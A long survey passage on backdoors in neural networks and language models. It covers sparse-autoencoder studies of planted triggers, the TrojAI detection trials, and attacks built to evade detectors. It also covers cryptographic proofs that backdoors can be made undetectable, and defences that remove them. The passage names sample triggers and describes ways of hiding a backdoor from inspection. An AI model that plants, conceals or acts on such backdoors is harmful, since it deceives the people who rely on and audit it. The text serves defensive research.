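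Unknown backdoors would be easier to find if different backdoors left a common trace. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted known backdoors in a model that already had an unknown one, and found that the known and unknown backdoors clustered together in the model's internal representations. Retraining the model to respond normally to the known triggers then reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41%. This helps with removing backdoors, but the clustering occurred after the researchers added their own, so it does not show that unrelated backdoors look alike from the start.

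### Recognising a trigger and controlling the behaviour

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,

where *b* is a constant, each *d*ⱼ is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and only a few of the numbers *h*ⱼ are above zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each component *j* will correspond to something recognisable, such as French text or a mention of fruit.

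Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to study Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. Adding the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" to an English prompt makes these models continue in French, and another three-word phrase makes them continue in German. The researchers looked for components that were active at the end of the trigger but not on ordinary requests for translation or other text. They then tested the components in two ways:

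- **Removal:** they set the components to zero on prompts with the trigger and checked whether the model still switched language.
- **Steering:** they added a component's direction on prompts without the trigger and checked whether the model switched.

In the model with eight billion parameters, components in three places detected the trigger perfectly or almost perfectly: the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the residual stream, which carries the accumulated result from one layer to the next. Only components in the residual stream gave much control over the behaviour. In one case, removing them reduced French responses to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and steering with one of them produced French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. A component in the attention output detected the trigger equally well, but removing the components selected there had no effect, and steering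 produced French only 1% of the time.

The components that recognise a trigger may therefore help detect a backdoor without helping to repair the model. An intervention can also stop a backdoor's behaviour even where steering can't cause it. At the same layer, removing components could stop the German backdoor completely, but steering never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text.

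The researchers also imitated an audit with an unknown trigger by removing the trigger phrases from the text used to train the autoencoders. Some components still produced French or German on more than 90% of prompts without the trigger. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with these autoencoders' versions, the triggers mostly stopped working, which suggests that the autoencoders had learned about the languages but not the link from the trigger to them. The imitation was also incomplete because the researchers still used triggered prompts to choose which components to test.

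Reese and colleagues tried a similar approach, but their result was inconclusive. They compared a clean question-answering model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully". As they had expected, in several layers of the backdoored model, the components active on triggered text overlapped less with those active on other text. But they saw the same drop when they compared harmless texts with each other, so they could not attribute it to the trigger.

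### Searching for the meaning of a trigger

If the defender can guess the target behaviour, a sparse autoencoder may help them work out what triggers it. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, using triggers defined by meaning. Their simplest method gives the model ordinary prompts, calculates how a small change in its activations would affect the probability of the target response, and ranks the autoencoder's components by how much they would raise that probability. If the trigger is any mention of fruit, components related to fruit should rank near the top.

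The approach worked on three versions of Llama 3.1 that the researchers had trained for the purpose. One refused to answer any prompt related to fruit, and the two highest-ranked components concerned fruit and harvests. Another was triggered only by prompts that involved both fruit and snow sports. The first ranking suggested snow, and after the researchers switched to prompts about snow, the next ranking suggested fruit. For the third model, Hua chose the trigger and told Qin only the target response. Using a related method, Qin found several candidate themes, tested prompts that combined them, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

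The fixed responses in these models contained hints about the triggers. For example, the fruit model's full response was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The method still worked when the researchers used only "I won't answer", but they describe the results as weak evidence.

The methods failed in more realistic tests. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. Starting from a warning against bananas, they tried to recover the connection with peanuts. None of the highest-ranked components involved peanuts, though some involved food safety and gluten, and others thunderstorms and computer code. The researchers then tested an ordinary Llama model, starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars. A component related to Mars appeared among the top ten at only one of three layers.

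In both tests, a related method found changes to the activations that produced the intended response, but the researchers could not connect them to the right concept. As with trigger inversion in images, a search can produce the target behaviour without revealing what an attacker would use. Versions of the method that did not use the target response failed even on the fruit model, and the researchers have stopped working on the problem.

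### Tracing an anomaly to one word

A defender who already has a suspicious prompt can search it for the trigger word. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic et al., 2026) presents a detector for models that process both images and text. The backdoors in this study are in the model's code rather than its learned weights. When the trigger appears, the code adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer.

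Activations normally change in a fairly regular way from one layer to the next, and the addition disturbs this pattern. The detector measures the similarity between each pair of neighbouring layers and compares the results with those for clean inputs. To explain an alarm, it finds the word with the most influence on the anomaly score. These were the results for two models:

| Model | Trigger | Triggered inputs caught | False alarms | Trigger ranked first | Alarm cleared by removing it |
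|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | "image" or "images" | 100% | 2.6% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| BLIP | Cyrillic letter resembling "o" | 92.4% | 9.93% | 94.0% | 87.8% |

The Qwen3-VL result is notable because "image" is an ordinary word in questions about pictures, so a filter for strange text would not have caught it. Removing the word and checking whether the alarm stops is a more direct test than the ranking alone.

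However, the method needs an input that already contains the trigger, and a false alarm rate of nearly 10% would be a serious burden for a service that handles many requests. Adding the same numbers at a single layer also produces an unusually abrupt change. Briglia and colleagues note that an attacker could spread the change over several layers, and a backdoor learned from poisoned examples may also produce a more gradual change.

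## Blind trials of detectors on thousands of models

Most of the researchers who built the detectors described so far planted the test backdoors themselves, so they knew what they were looking for. In the TrojAI programme, by contrast, one group of organisations trained the models, and competing research teams wrote programs to find the backdoors. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, in rounds that ran from June 2020 to December 2024.

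| Type of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as sentiment classification and question answering | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6,790 |
| Cyber security, such as malware detection | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning agents | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 918 |
| Large language models | 194 |

The language models had up to 9 billion parameters, but they made up only 1% of the total.

### How the trials worked

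In each round, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released some of the models with labels showing which had backdoors. It kept a test set hidden, and usually a second set called the holdout set. Teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on the hidden models without an internet connection. For each model, the detector had to give the probability that the model contained a backdoor. Teams could not inspect the hidden models or intervene while their detectors ran.

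Teams could submit a new version of their detector about every 12 hours and see its score, so they could have tuned it to the test set by trial and error. NIST could use the holdout set to check for this.

The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.693, and the target in the early rounds was half that. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

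A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use if few models have backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, where half the models have backdoors, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

### Deciding what counts as a trojan

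The organisers defined a trojan as a backdoor that makes a network respond in a specific way to a specific trigger. A detector can fail to distinguish trojans from ordinary misclassifications and adversarial patches.

To reduce the confusion, the organisers required high accuracy on clean inputs and used adversarial training. They also put triggers on training images of the wrong class and kept the correct labels, so the network would learn the intended combination of trigger and class.

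The backdoors also had to be strong. In the question-answering round of August 2023, a backdoored model needed an F1 score (a measure of how well its answers match the intended ones) above 0.75 on both clean and triggered questions. In the April 2024 round for pretrained language models, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. Another 28,235 models either failed the accuracy requirements or were surplus.

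The correct answer for each model therefore came from the organisers' records of what they had done to it. This let the organisers score detectors without settling how a planted trigger differs from a natural one. It also meant that a detector lost points for flagging a clean model with a natural trigger, even if an attacker could have used that trigger.

Reese and colleagues note that some of the models recorded as clean in round 5 were poisoned. This may explain some of the 36 clean models that detectors from at least half the teams misjudged in that round.

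### Searching for triggers and inspecting weights

The teams mostly used trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's parameters, without running the model on any inputs.

In a typical weight analysis, the detector calculates statistics for each layer, such as the mean and spread of the weights and the largest singular values of the weight matrix. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from the labelled models which combinations of statistics indicate a backdoor.

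Another version uses the weights themselves. It puts all of a model's weights into one long list *T* and calculates

P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*T* + *b*)),

where *w* and *b* are numbers fitted to the labelled models. There are far more weights than labelled models, so the method first selects the 25 most informative blocks of weights and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. It can also subtract the weights of a clean reference model, which leaves mainly the changes made during fine-tuning.

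This method has a problem with networks trained from scratch. The units in a layer can change places without affecting what the network computes, so two networks may have similar weights in different positions. Sorting the weights in each block by size removes this difference. On models from a separate competition, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one type of road-sign classifier. When the models came from a shared pretrained network, their weights were already aligned and sorting discarded useful information, which lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one such group.

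These are the best ROC-AUC values that Reese and colleagues list for each strategy in some of the later rounds:

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | not listed | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
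| LavaWorld agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | not listed | 0.97 |
| Randomized LavaWorld agents, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Pretrained language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | not listed |

In the eight rounds before these, the best inversion scores were between 0.91 and 0.95. Different teams reported the figures for their own methods, so small differences between the columns mean little.

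Some methods in the inversion column do not reconstruct a trigger. For example, the detector for LavaWorld agents measured how much small changes in the agent's view affected its choices. Nearby lava made a clean agent less likely to move towards it, but it did not have this effect on the backdoored agent that the team examined.

BAIT, which tied for first place in the April 2024 round, searches for the target text that a backdoor makes the model produce, instead of the trigger. In a model trained to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT adds one possible first token after many ordinary prompts and checks whether the model then continues with the same very probable text. This search is feasible because it has to try only each token in the vocabulary, not every possible trigger phrase.

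The test set in that round had only 12 models, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The organisers also found that fixed triggers and responses made these backdoors easy to detect. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words whenever a prompt ended in "mercury". In a later round, the models answered the user's question correctly and then moved into an advertisement whose wording varied. BAIT searches for one fixed continuation, so it seems less suited to such a backdoor.

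### Where each strategy got worse

Weight analysis performed poorly when the models became more varied. The object-detection round of August 2022 used two network designs and one data set, and the linear method scored 0.96. In February 2023, with three designs and several data sets, the linear method's main version scored 0.52, close to chance. The best method based on layer statistics reached 0.75.

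The detector's accuracy also fell as model size increased, even when the data set and trigger stayed the same. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes. But a larger network also gives the classifier more statistics to learn from, which makes overfitting more likely when few labelled models are available. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

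The main difficulty for trigger inversion was computing time. In August 2022, detectors had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed about 50 hours because they had to consider so many combinations of objects, labels and positions. A new method, ODSCAN, cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early.

The evaluators also looked for the types of model that detectors got wrong. For each of the better detectors, they trained a decision tree to predict its mistakes from properties of the models, then measured which properties mattered most.

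In the image round of September 2022, detectors were over 20% less accurate on backdoored models when none of the triggers was a colour filter. This is surprising because filters defeat simple inversion methods. Weight analysis, which does not depend on the trigger's shape, succeeded in that round, and this may partly explain the result.

In the mixed text round, detectors correctly classified only 32% of models with one type of phrase trigger, compared with 86% of the other models. They mostly judged the models with this trigger clean, which a single score for the whole round would not show. Such findings are tentative because the rounds covered few of the possible combinations of settings. For one image round, the evaluators estimated 900 million possible combinations and had about 300 models.

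### Triggers with low success rates

An attacker may not need a reliable trigger. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. TrojAI's official rounds excluded many unreliable triggers, so the evaluators ran two additional tests with models that had not met the rounds' requirements.

For question answering, the researchers chose models that did well on clean questions but had F1 scores mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, and never above 0.6, on triggered ones. They ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024, using the original clean models for comparison. The median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

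The result was very different for pretrained language models. Four teams had a perfect score in the official round, but when the evaluators tested each team's best detector on 12 new models, some did much worse, and the worst was close to random guessing.

The second test is too small to give a precise estimate of the loss. Its triggers were also not necessarily very weak, because the evaluators included any model whose triggers all had success rates below 95%. In the first test, slightly more of the weakly backdoored models had low accuracy on clean questions, which may have made them easier to detect.

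The two tests show that a weaker trigger is not always harder to detect. Detectors for question answering may have responded to traces of the poisoning that remained even when the backdoor rarely worked. A method like BAIT relies on the model making the target text very probable, so it has a weaker signal to detect when training has only partly succeeded.

This is a problem for any definition that requires a trigger to exceed a fixed success rate. With TrojAI's thresholds, all these models would count as free of trojans, even though they contain deliberately planted backdoors, some of which an attacker could still use. Measuring strength on a continuous scale avoids the arbitrary cut-off, but then natural triggers with similar success rates qualify too.

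Khaddaj and colleagues' feature strength is a different measure. It depends on how much one more poisoned example would help the attack, so a half-learned trigger could have a high feature strength despite a low success rate. The TrojAI tests did not measure feature strength.

### Overfitting and transfer

Some detectors learned features of the released models that did not generalize to the hidden ones. In the image round of February 2021, several early submissions from one team did very well on the released models but poorly on both hidden sets, the test set and the holdout set. A later version did worse on the released models and better on the hidden ones. In the submissions the evaluators examined, scores were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

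Transfer between rounds was a more persistent problem. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in December 2020 but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team improved over time, and its February 2021 detectors also did well on models from August 2020 and reasonably well on those from December 2020.

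All three rounds involved the same task. Moving a method to another type of data, such as from images to text, took substantial work, and a technique that worked well in one domain often failed in another. Some transfers within a domain succeeded. The detector for LavaWorld agents scored 0.99 in its original environment and 0.98 in Randomized LavaWorld without adjustment, even though the trigger had changed from an unnatural input to an arrangement of ordinary lava squares.

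Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the benefit varied on the holdout models. This suggests the teams' detectors made partly different mistakes.

### Making triggers recognisable to people

A TrojAI detector only had to give a probability. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) required entrants to show people what the triggers were. It used one ImageNet classifier with 16 planted backdoors. Entrants knew 12 of the triggers and had to produce images that let other people identify them. The other four were secret, and entrants could use any method to discover them.

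Eight of the triggers, including all the secret ones, were natural features, which are ordinary objects such as a fork or a chair. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, explains how to plant them. A separate network finds training images that already contain the object, so no image has to be edited, and about one image in 1,500 gets the target label. These triggers succeeded only 17.6% to 42.8% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for the patches and image styles.

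One of the TrojAI evaluation teams entered a method called FEUD. It searches for a patch that produces the target label, uses another model to describe the patch in words, and then uses an image generator to make it look more natural. A hundred people tried to identify each trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. These are some of the results:

| Trigger | Type | Attack success rate | People who identified it |
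|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | Patch | 93.3% | 92% |
| Strawberry | Patch | 92.0% | 17% |
| Elephant skin | Style | 100% | 5% |
| Jaguar | Style | 98.1% | 13% |
| Fork | Natural feature | 30.8% | 85% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | 37.2% | 88% |
| Apple | Natural feature | 38.7% | 3% |

A high success rate did not make a trigger easier to identify. The elephant-skin style always worked, but almost nobody recognised it in FEUD's images, while most people recognised the fork. This is partly because the team developed FEUD mainly for patches. Most other entries also did poorly on styles. FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate in the competition.

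### How other defences are tested

Researchers usually test backdoor defences under narrower conditions than TrojAI's. Of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed in November 2025, over 73% tested defences on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and only about 20% used ImageNet. Most tests involved simple, visible patches and wrongly labelled training images. Clean-label attacks were rare, and researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew how it worked.

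Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that results varied greatly with the data set, network design and attack. Some defences did much worse on harder data sets and against less visible attacks than the original papers had reported. About 80% of the papers came with source code, which makes such checks possible.

TrojAI filled some of these gaps. Several of its malware rounds used clean-label attacks, and the organisers tried existing detectors on the Android models to make that round difficult. The strongest detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one of the attacks. The competing teams nevertheless reached 0.99.

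The programme did less to test detectors against attackers who adapt to them, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that its work on advanced attacks was limited. One of the programme's own teams developed such an attack, GRASP, which trains a backdoor so that the gradients used in trigger inversion no longer lead to the trigger. GRASP evaded gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective.

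## Proofs that some triggers cannot be found

GRASP evades detectors that follow gradients, but another kind of detector might still catch it. Settling whether an attacker could hide a backdoor from every possible detector requires a proof, because experiments can only test detectors that already exist. Each proof depends on assumptions about the attacker, the model and the defender's computing power.

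### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

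The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a model *h*. The attacker's returns a model *h̃* and a key, which turns an input *x* into a similar input *x*′ for which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. A detector *A* examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector,

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]| is negligible.

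"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter *n*, and "negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of *n*. An efficient detector that flagged 60% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones would have a gap of 0.5, so the backdoor would be detectable. When no efficient detector has more than a negligible gap, computer scientists call the backdoored and clean models computationally indistinguishable.

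The definition has a black-box version, in which the detector can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which it can also read all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a theorem for each:

- **Queries only:** for any training procedure, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find through queries. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography needs this assumption too.
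- **All weights visible:** an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in two types of network with one hidden layer of random weights. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other relies on the difficulty of finding a pattern hidden in random data.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) applies the query-only result to image classifiers. It also applies the result to benign purposes, such as letting owners prove that a model is theirs.

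### The secret key

An attacker with the key can change the prediction for almost any input, so these triggers have the large influence that any working trigger needs. But a defender can measure this influence only on inputs that contain the trigger. By the query-only theorem, nobody without the key can efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. This holds even for someone who can read the model's code, although the code may reveal that there is a backdoor.

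Suppose the two models disagree on one input in 2¹²⁸. A defender who tried a trillion random inputs per second since the beginning of the universe would have about one chance in a billion of finding one. Trigger inversion is much more efficient than random guessing, so the proof needs a cryptographic assumption. Any efficient search that could find the trigger could also break the cryptography.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that observing many triggered inputs does not make someone better at producing a new one. By contrast, anyone with enough skill and computing time can look for natural triggers and ordinary adversarial examples.

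The backdoors in the white-box theorem lack this protection, because one triggered input can be enough to reveal how to trigger the others. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for one of the two types, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. This type of backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the attacker no advantage over someone without the key.

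These theorems also limit what a user can verify about a model. Suppose a training method guarantees that no small change to an input can alter the prediction. An attacker could produce a model in which almost every input has a small change that alters its prediction, and no efficient query-based test could distinguish it from a model trained by the safe method. Such a test therefore cannot certify that a model from an untrusted supplier is robust.

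### Deep networks with all weights visible

The networks in the 2022 white-box theorem are much simpler than those in common use. In May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues extended the approach to pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They assumed an attacker who can change the weights directly, and proved that detecting the change is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, a statistical problem.

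This problem is to decide whether a set of random points with many coordinates is pure noise or is spread slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. When the extra spread is small enough, no known efficient algorithm can do this reliably, and researchers widely believe that none exists. Under this assumption, the theorem covers every efficient detector, even one that can read all the weights and whose designer knows the general attack method.

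However, the proof compares backdoored models with clean reference models made by adding random noise to the original weights. The researchers argue that this is fair because, under a condition on how confidently the original model classifies its inputs, the noise does not change any prediction, so a sound detector must accept the reference models. But developers do not normally publish models with added noise. A detector that rejected both the backdoored models and the noisy reference models would be unsound by this standard but could still be useful in practice.

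The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning the detector's advantage approaches zero as the network's layers get wider. It does not give a figure for a network of a particular size. In experiments with nine combinations of network and data set, the attack lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. A user who knew the original's accuracy might notice the larger drops.

Existing detectors did badly on these models. Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and FeatureRE, which searches for triggers using internal representations, had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means being right 56% of the time when half the models have backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time for all three network designs.

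The theorem that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026 also covers detectors with unlimited computing time. It bounds the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] and Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1] that any detector *A* could achieve. If the input has *n* numbers and the first layer reduces them to *m*, the distance is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. With *n* = 1,000,000 and *m* = 100, this is 0.01. A detector given a clean or backdoored model with equal probability would then be right at most about 50.5% of the time.

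The result applies to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must have random weights that stay fixed during training, and its output must be much smaller than its input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

For any input, the backdoor's key gives a very different input that the network maps to almost the same output, whereas the triggers described so far produce a target label. In one demonstration, the network's outputs for a picture of a boot and an altered version of it were much closer together than its outputs for two ordinary pictures of boots. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such pairs to cause false matches or missed detections.

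Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, but finding them is very hard if the usual assumptions about lattices hold. The attacker's model is statistically almost identical to an honestly trained one, so the backdoor is similar to a natural trigger. The main difference is that only the attacker knows where to find a pair and how to use it.

### When poisoned data can plant a backdoor

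In the cryptographic results, the attacker trains the model or edits its weights. An attacker who can only add examples to a data set has much less control. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when such an attacker can succeed. They consider a learner that picks a classifier with the fewest training errors from a fixed class. The trigger must leave the correct label unchanged.

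Whether an attack can meet their criteria depends on the problem's memorization capacity. This is the largest number *k* of separate groups of irrelevant inputs such that, for any labeling of the groups, some classifier in the class assigns those labels and still classifies ordinary data correctly with probability 1. Such an attack is possible if and only if at least one group of triggered inputs meets this condition.

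Suppose ordinary emails never contain a particular character. A spam filter can give that character any weight without changing its decisions on ordinary emails, so an attacker can train the filter to treat emails containing it as "not spam". Now suppose a classifier can only compare a single number with a cut-off, and ordinary data cover every possible value. An attacker cannot add a backdoor to this classifier, because any change to the cut-off would cause mistakes on ordinary data.

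Modern networks have a lot of spare capacity. Manoj and Blum proved that, for linear classifiers whose inputs have many more dimensions than the data use, even a randomly chosen direction is likely to work as a trigger. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success depends on the complexity of the class of classifiers and the desired success rate, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned fraction can be tiny when the clean dataset is large. This is consistent with experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, although the theorem does not cover those models.

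Some poisoning can also be detected. Suppose the clean data leave a known margin on either side of the boundary between two classes, and the trigger moves inputs by no more than that margin. With enough wrongly labelled poisoned examples, no linear classifier can fit the whole training set with the expected margin, which shows that the data are contaminated. Manoj and Blum also proved that, under certain assumptions, identifying poisoned examples is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists the backdoor. A later version of this work is a chapter of Manoj's (2025) thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*.

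### The limits of a universal detector

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, also study an attacker who controls only part of the training data. They ask whether one detector could work for every clean data distribution and every attack on it. Clean examples come from a distribution *P*₀, and the attacker replaces a share of them with examples from another distribution *P*_b. The detector must decide whether this happened.

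One proof shows that if the number of possible examples is infinite, then for any detector there is some case in which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector sees the entire training set and knows *P*₀ exactly. It also holds when the two distributions barely overlap, so the result differs from the argument that a poisoned data set can be identical to a clean one.

If there are |*X*| possible examples, a universal detector with an error rate of at most α needs a training set of at least about

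√(β·|*X*|·ln(1/2α))

examples, where β limits how much the two distributions may overlap. An extreme case shows why the number is so large. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over all possible images, while the attacker's come from a secret subset containing one in a thousand of them. Each poisoned image looks like any other. The defender would have to wait until images started to repeat unusually often, which takes a huge sample.

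For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound is in the tens for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, it is about 10³⁶⁹⁷. Pichler and colleagues, like Khaddaj and colleagues, conclude that detectors must rely on assumptions about the data or the attack. The theorem does not rule out success under such assumptions, and real photographs are far from uniformly random pixels. Pichler and colleagues also prove that universal detection is possible when |*X*| is small enough relative to the training set.

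### Catching a trigger when someone uses it

A defender who monitors a model in use has an advantage over one who inspects it beforehand, because the attacker eventually has to submit a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function *f* from an agreed class.
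2. Chance selects a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function *f*\* from the same class that disagrees with *f* on *x*\*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, and has to decide which.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look exactly alike. This restriction matters because real attackers usually choose their triggers. The trigger in the game is also a single input rather than a pattern that works on many inputs.

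With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − *c*·*d*·ε, for some constant *c*. Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender's chance of losing is about *c* in a thousand.

The defender does this by learning several new functions from small random samples labelled by the suspect function. Most samples will miss the few altered inputs, so most of the new functions should behave like the clean function. If most of them give a different output from the suspect function on the input under test, the defender raises an alarm.

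This strategy can take far too long. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class that can be learned efficiently. But no efficient defence exists for the class of reasonably small Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled by a method called indistinguishability obfuscation. Neural networks can compute anything that such circuits can, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for all neural networks either.

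Defence can be very easy for a more restricted class of models, such as decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, then gives an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer that comes after 30 questions applies to only one input in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, a random input has less than one chance in a million of needing 30 questions or more. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must change an answer that comes after many questions, so the defender only has to count the questions the tree asks about an input, which is faster than learning a new tree.

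### Why detectors still succeed in experiments

The cryptographic theorems show that an attacker can hide a backdoor, but some backdoors may still be detectable. Most of the attacks that detectors caught in experiments used poisoned training data, and their creators were not trying to meet the theorems' definitions of a hidden backdoor. A high detection rate in TrojAI is evidence about the kinds of backdoor that the organisers planted.

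Poisoned data may be harder to hide because an honest training algorithm determines how the network represents the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues write that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", citing spectral signatures, but they do not prove this. Spectral signatures missed some ordinary poisoning attacks in later tests, but this does not show that those attacks are undetectable, because another method might find them.

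The strongest-feature approach has a different gap. Its lemmas about feature strength do not apply when an attacker creates a backdoor by editing the weights, because this requires no poisoned examples.

The theorems matter most to someone who gets a finished model from an untrusted supplier, which was TrojAI's main concern. If a detector finds nothing in such a model, familiar kinds of backdoor are less likely, but the result gives little assurance against an attacker who knows how to use cryptography.

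### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove backdoors without looking for them to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The idea behind these methods comes from earlier work on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping around at 100, but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, such as 68, and asks the program for 37 + 68, which is 5, and 45 − 68, which is 77. The user then asks the program to add 5 and 77, which gives 82. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result. This works even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong.

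The same approach can protect a model that is accurate on most inputs but wrong on one that an attacker chose. The defender queries the model on random inputs that look like ordinary data and combines the answers to work out a label for the input they want to classify. An attacker who corrupted enough ordinary inputs to make this label wrong would also make the model noticeably less accurate.

Combining the answers requires some knowledge of how the true labels depend on the input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives methods for labels that are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for a broader class that includes shallow decision trees. These methods guarantee that the corrected output will be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. They need only query access to the suspect model and assume nothing about it that the defender cannot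 check. However, the labels of photographs or texts are unlikely to follow such simple rules, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary.

Randomized smoothing is a simpler technique that averages the model's predictions over several noisy copies of the input. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that this can neutralise a backdoor if the attacker's changes are much smaller than the noise and the true labels vary smoothly. Smoothing gives no protection against larger changes. An attacker who targets one input can also corrupt the model's answers for all nearby inputs.

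The same 2022 paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it computes the same function but no longer changes under further training by gradient descent, so retraining may have no effect on a backdoor. In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, retraining on clean data weakened the backdoor in some networks much more than in others.

A customer could instead ask the supplier for a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. This would not be enough by itself, because the attacker in the 2022 white-box theorem follows the program and tampers only with its random numbers. The customer would also have to supply those numbers or verify that they were truly random. The proof is much less useful when the customer relies on the supplier to design the training.
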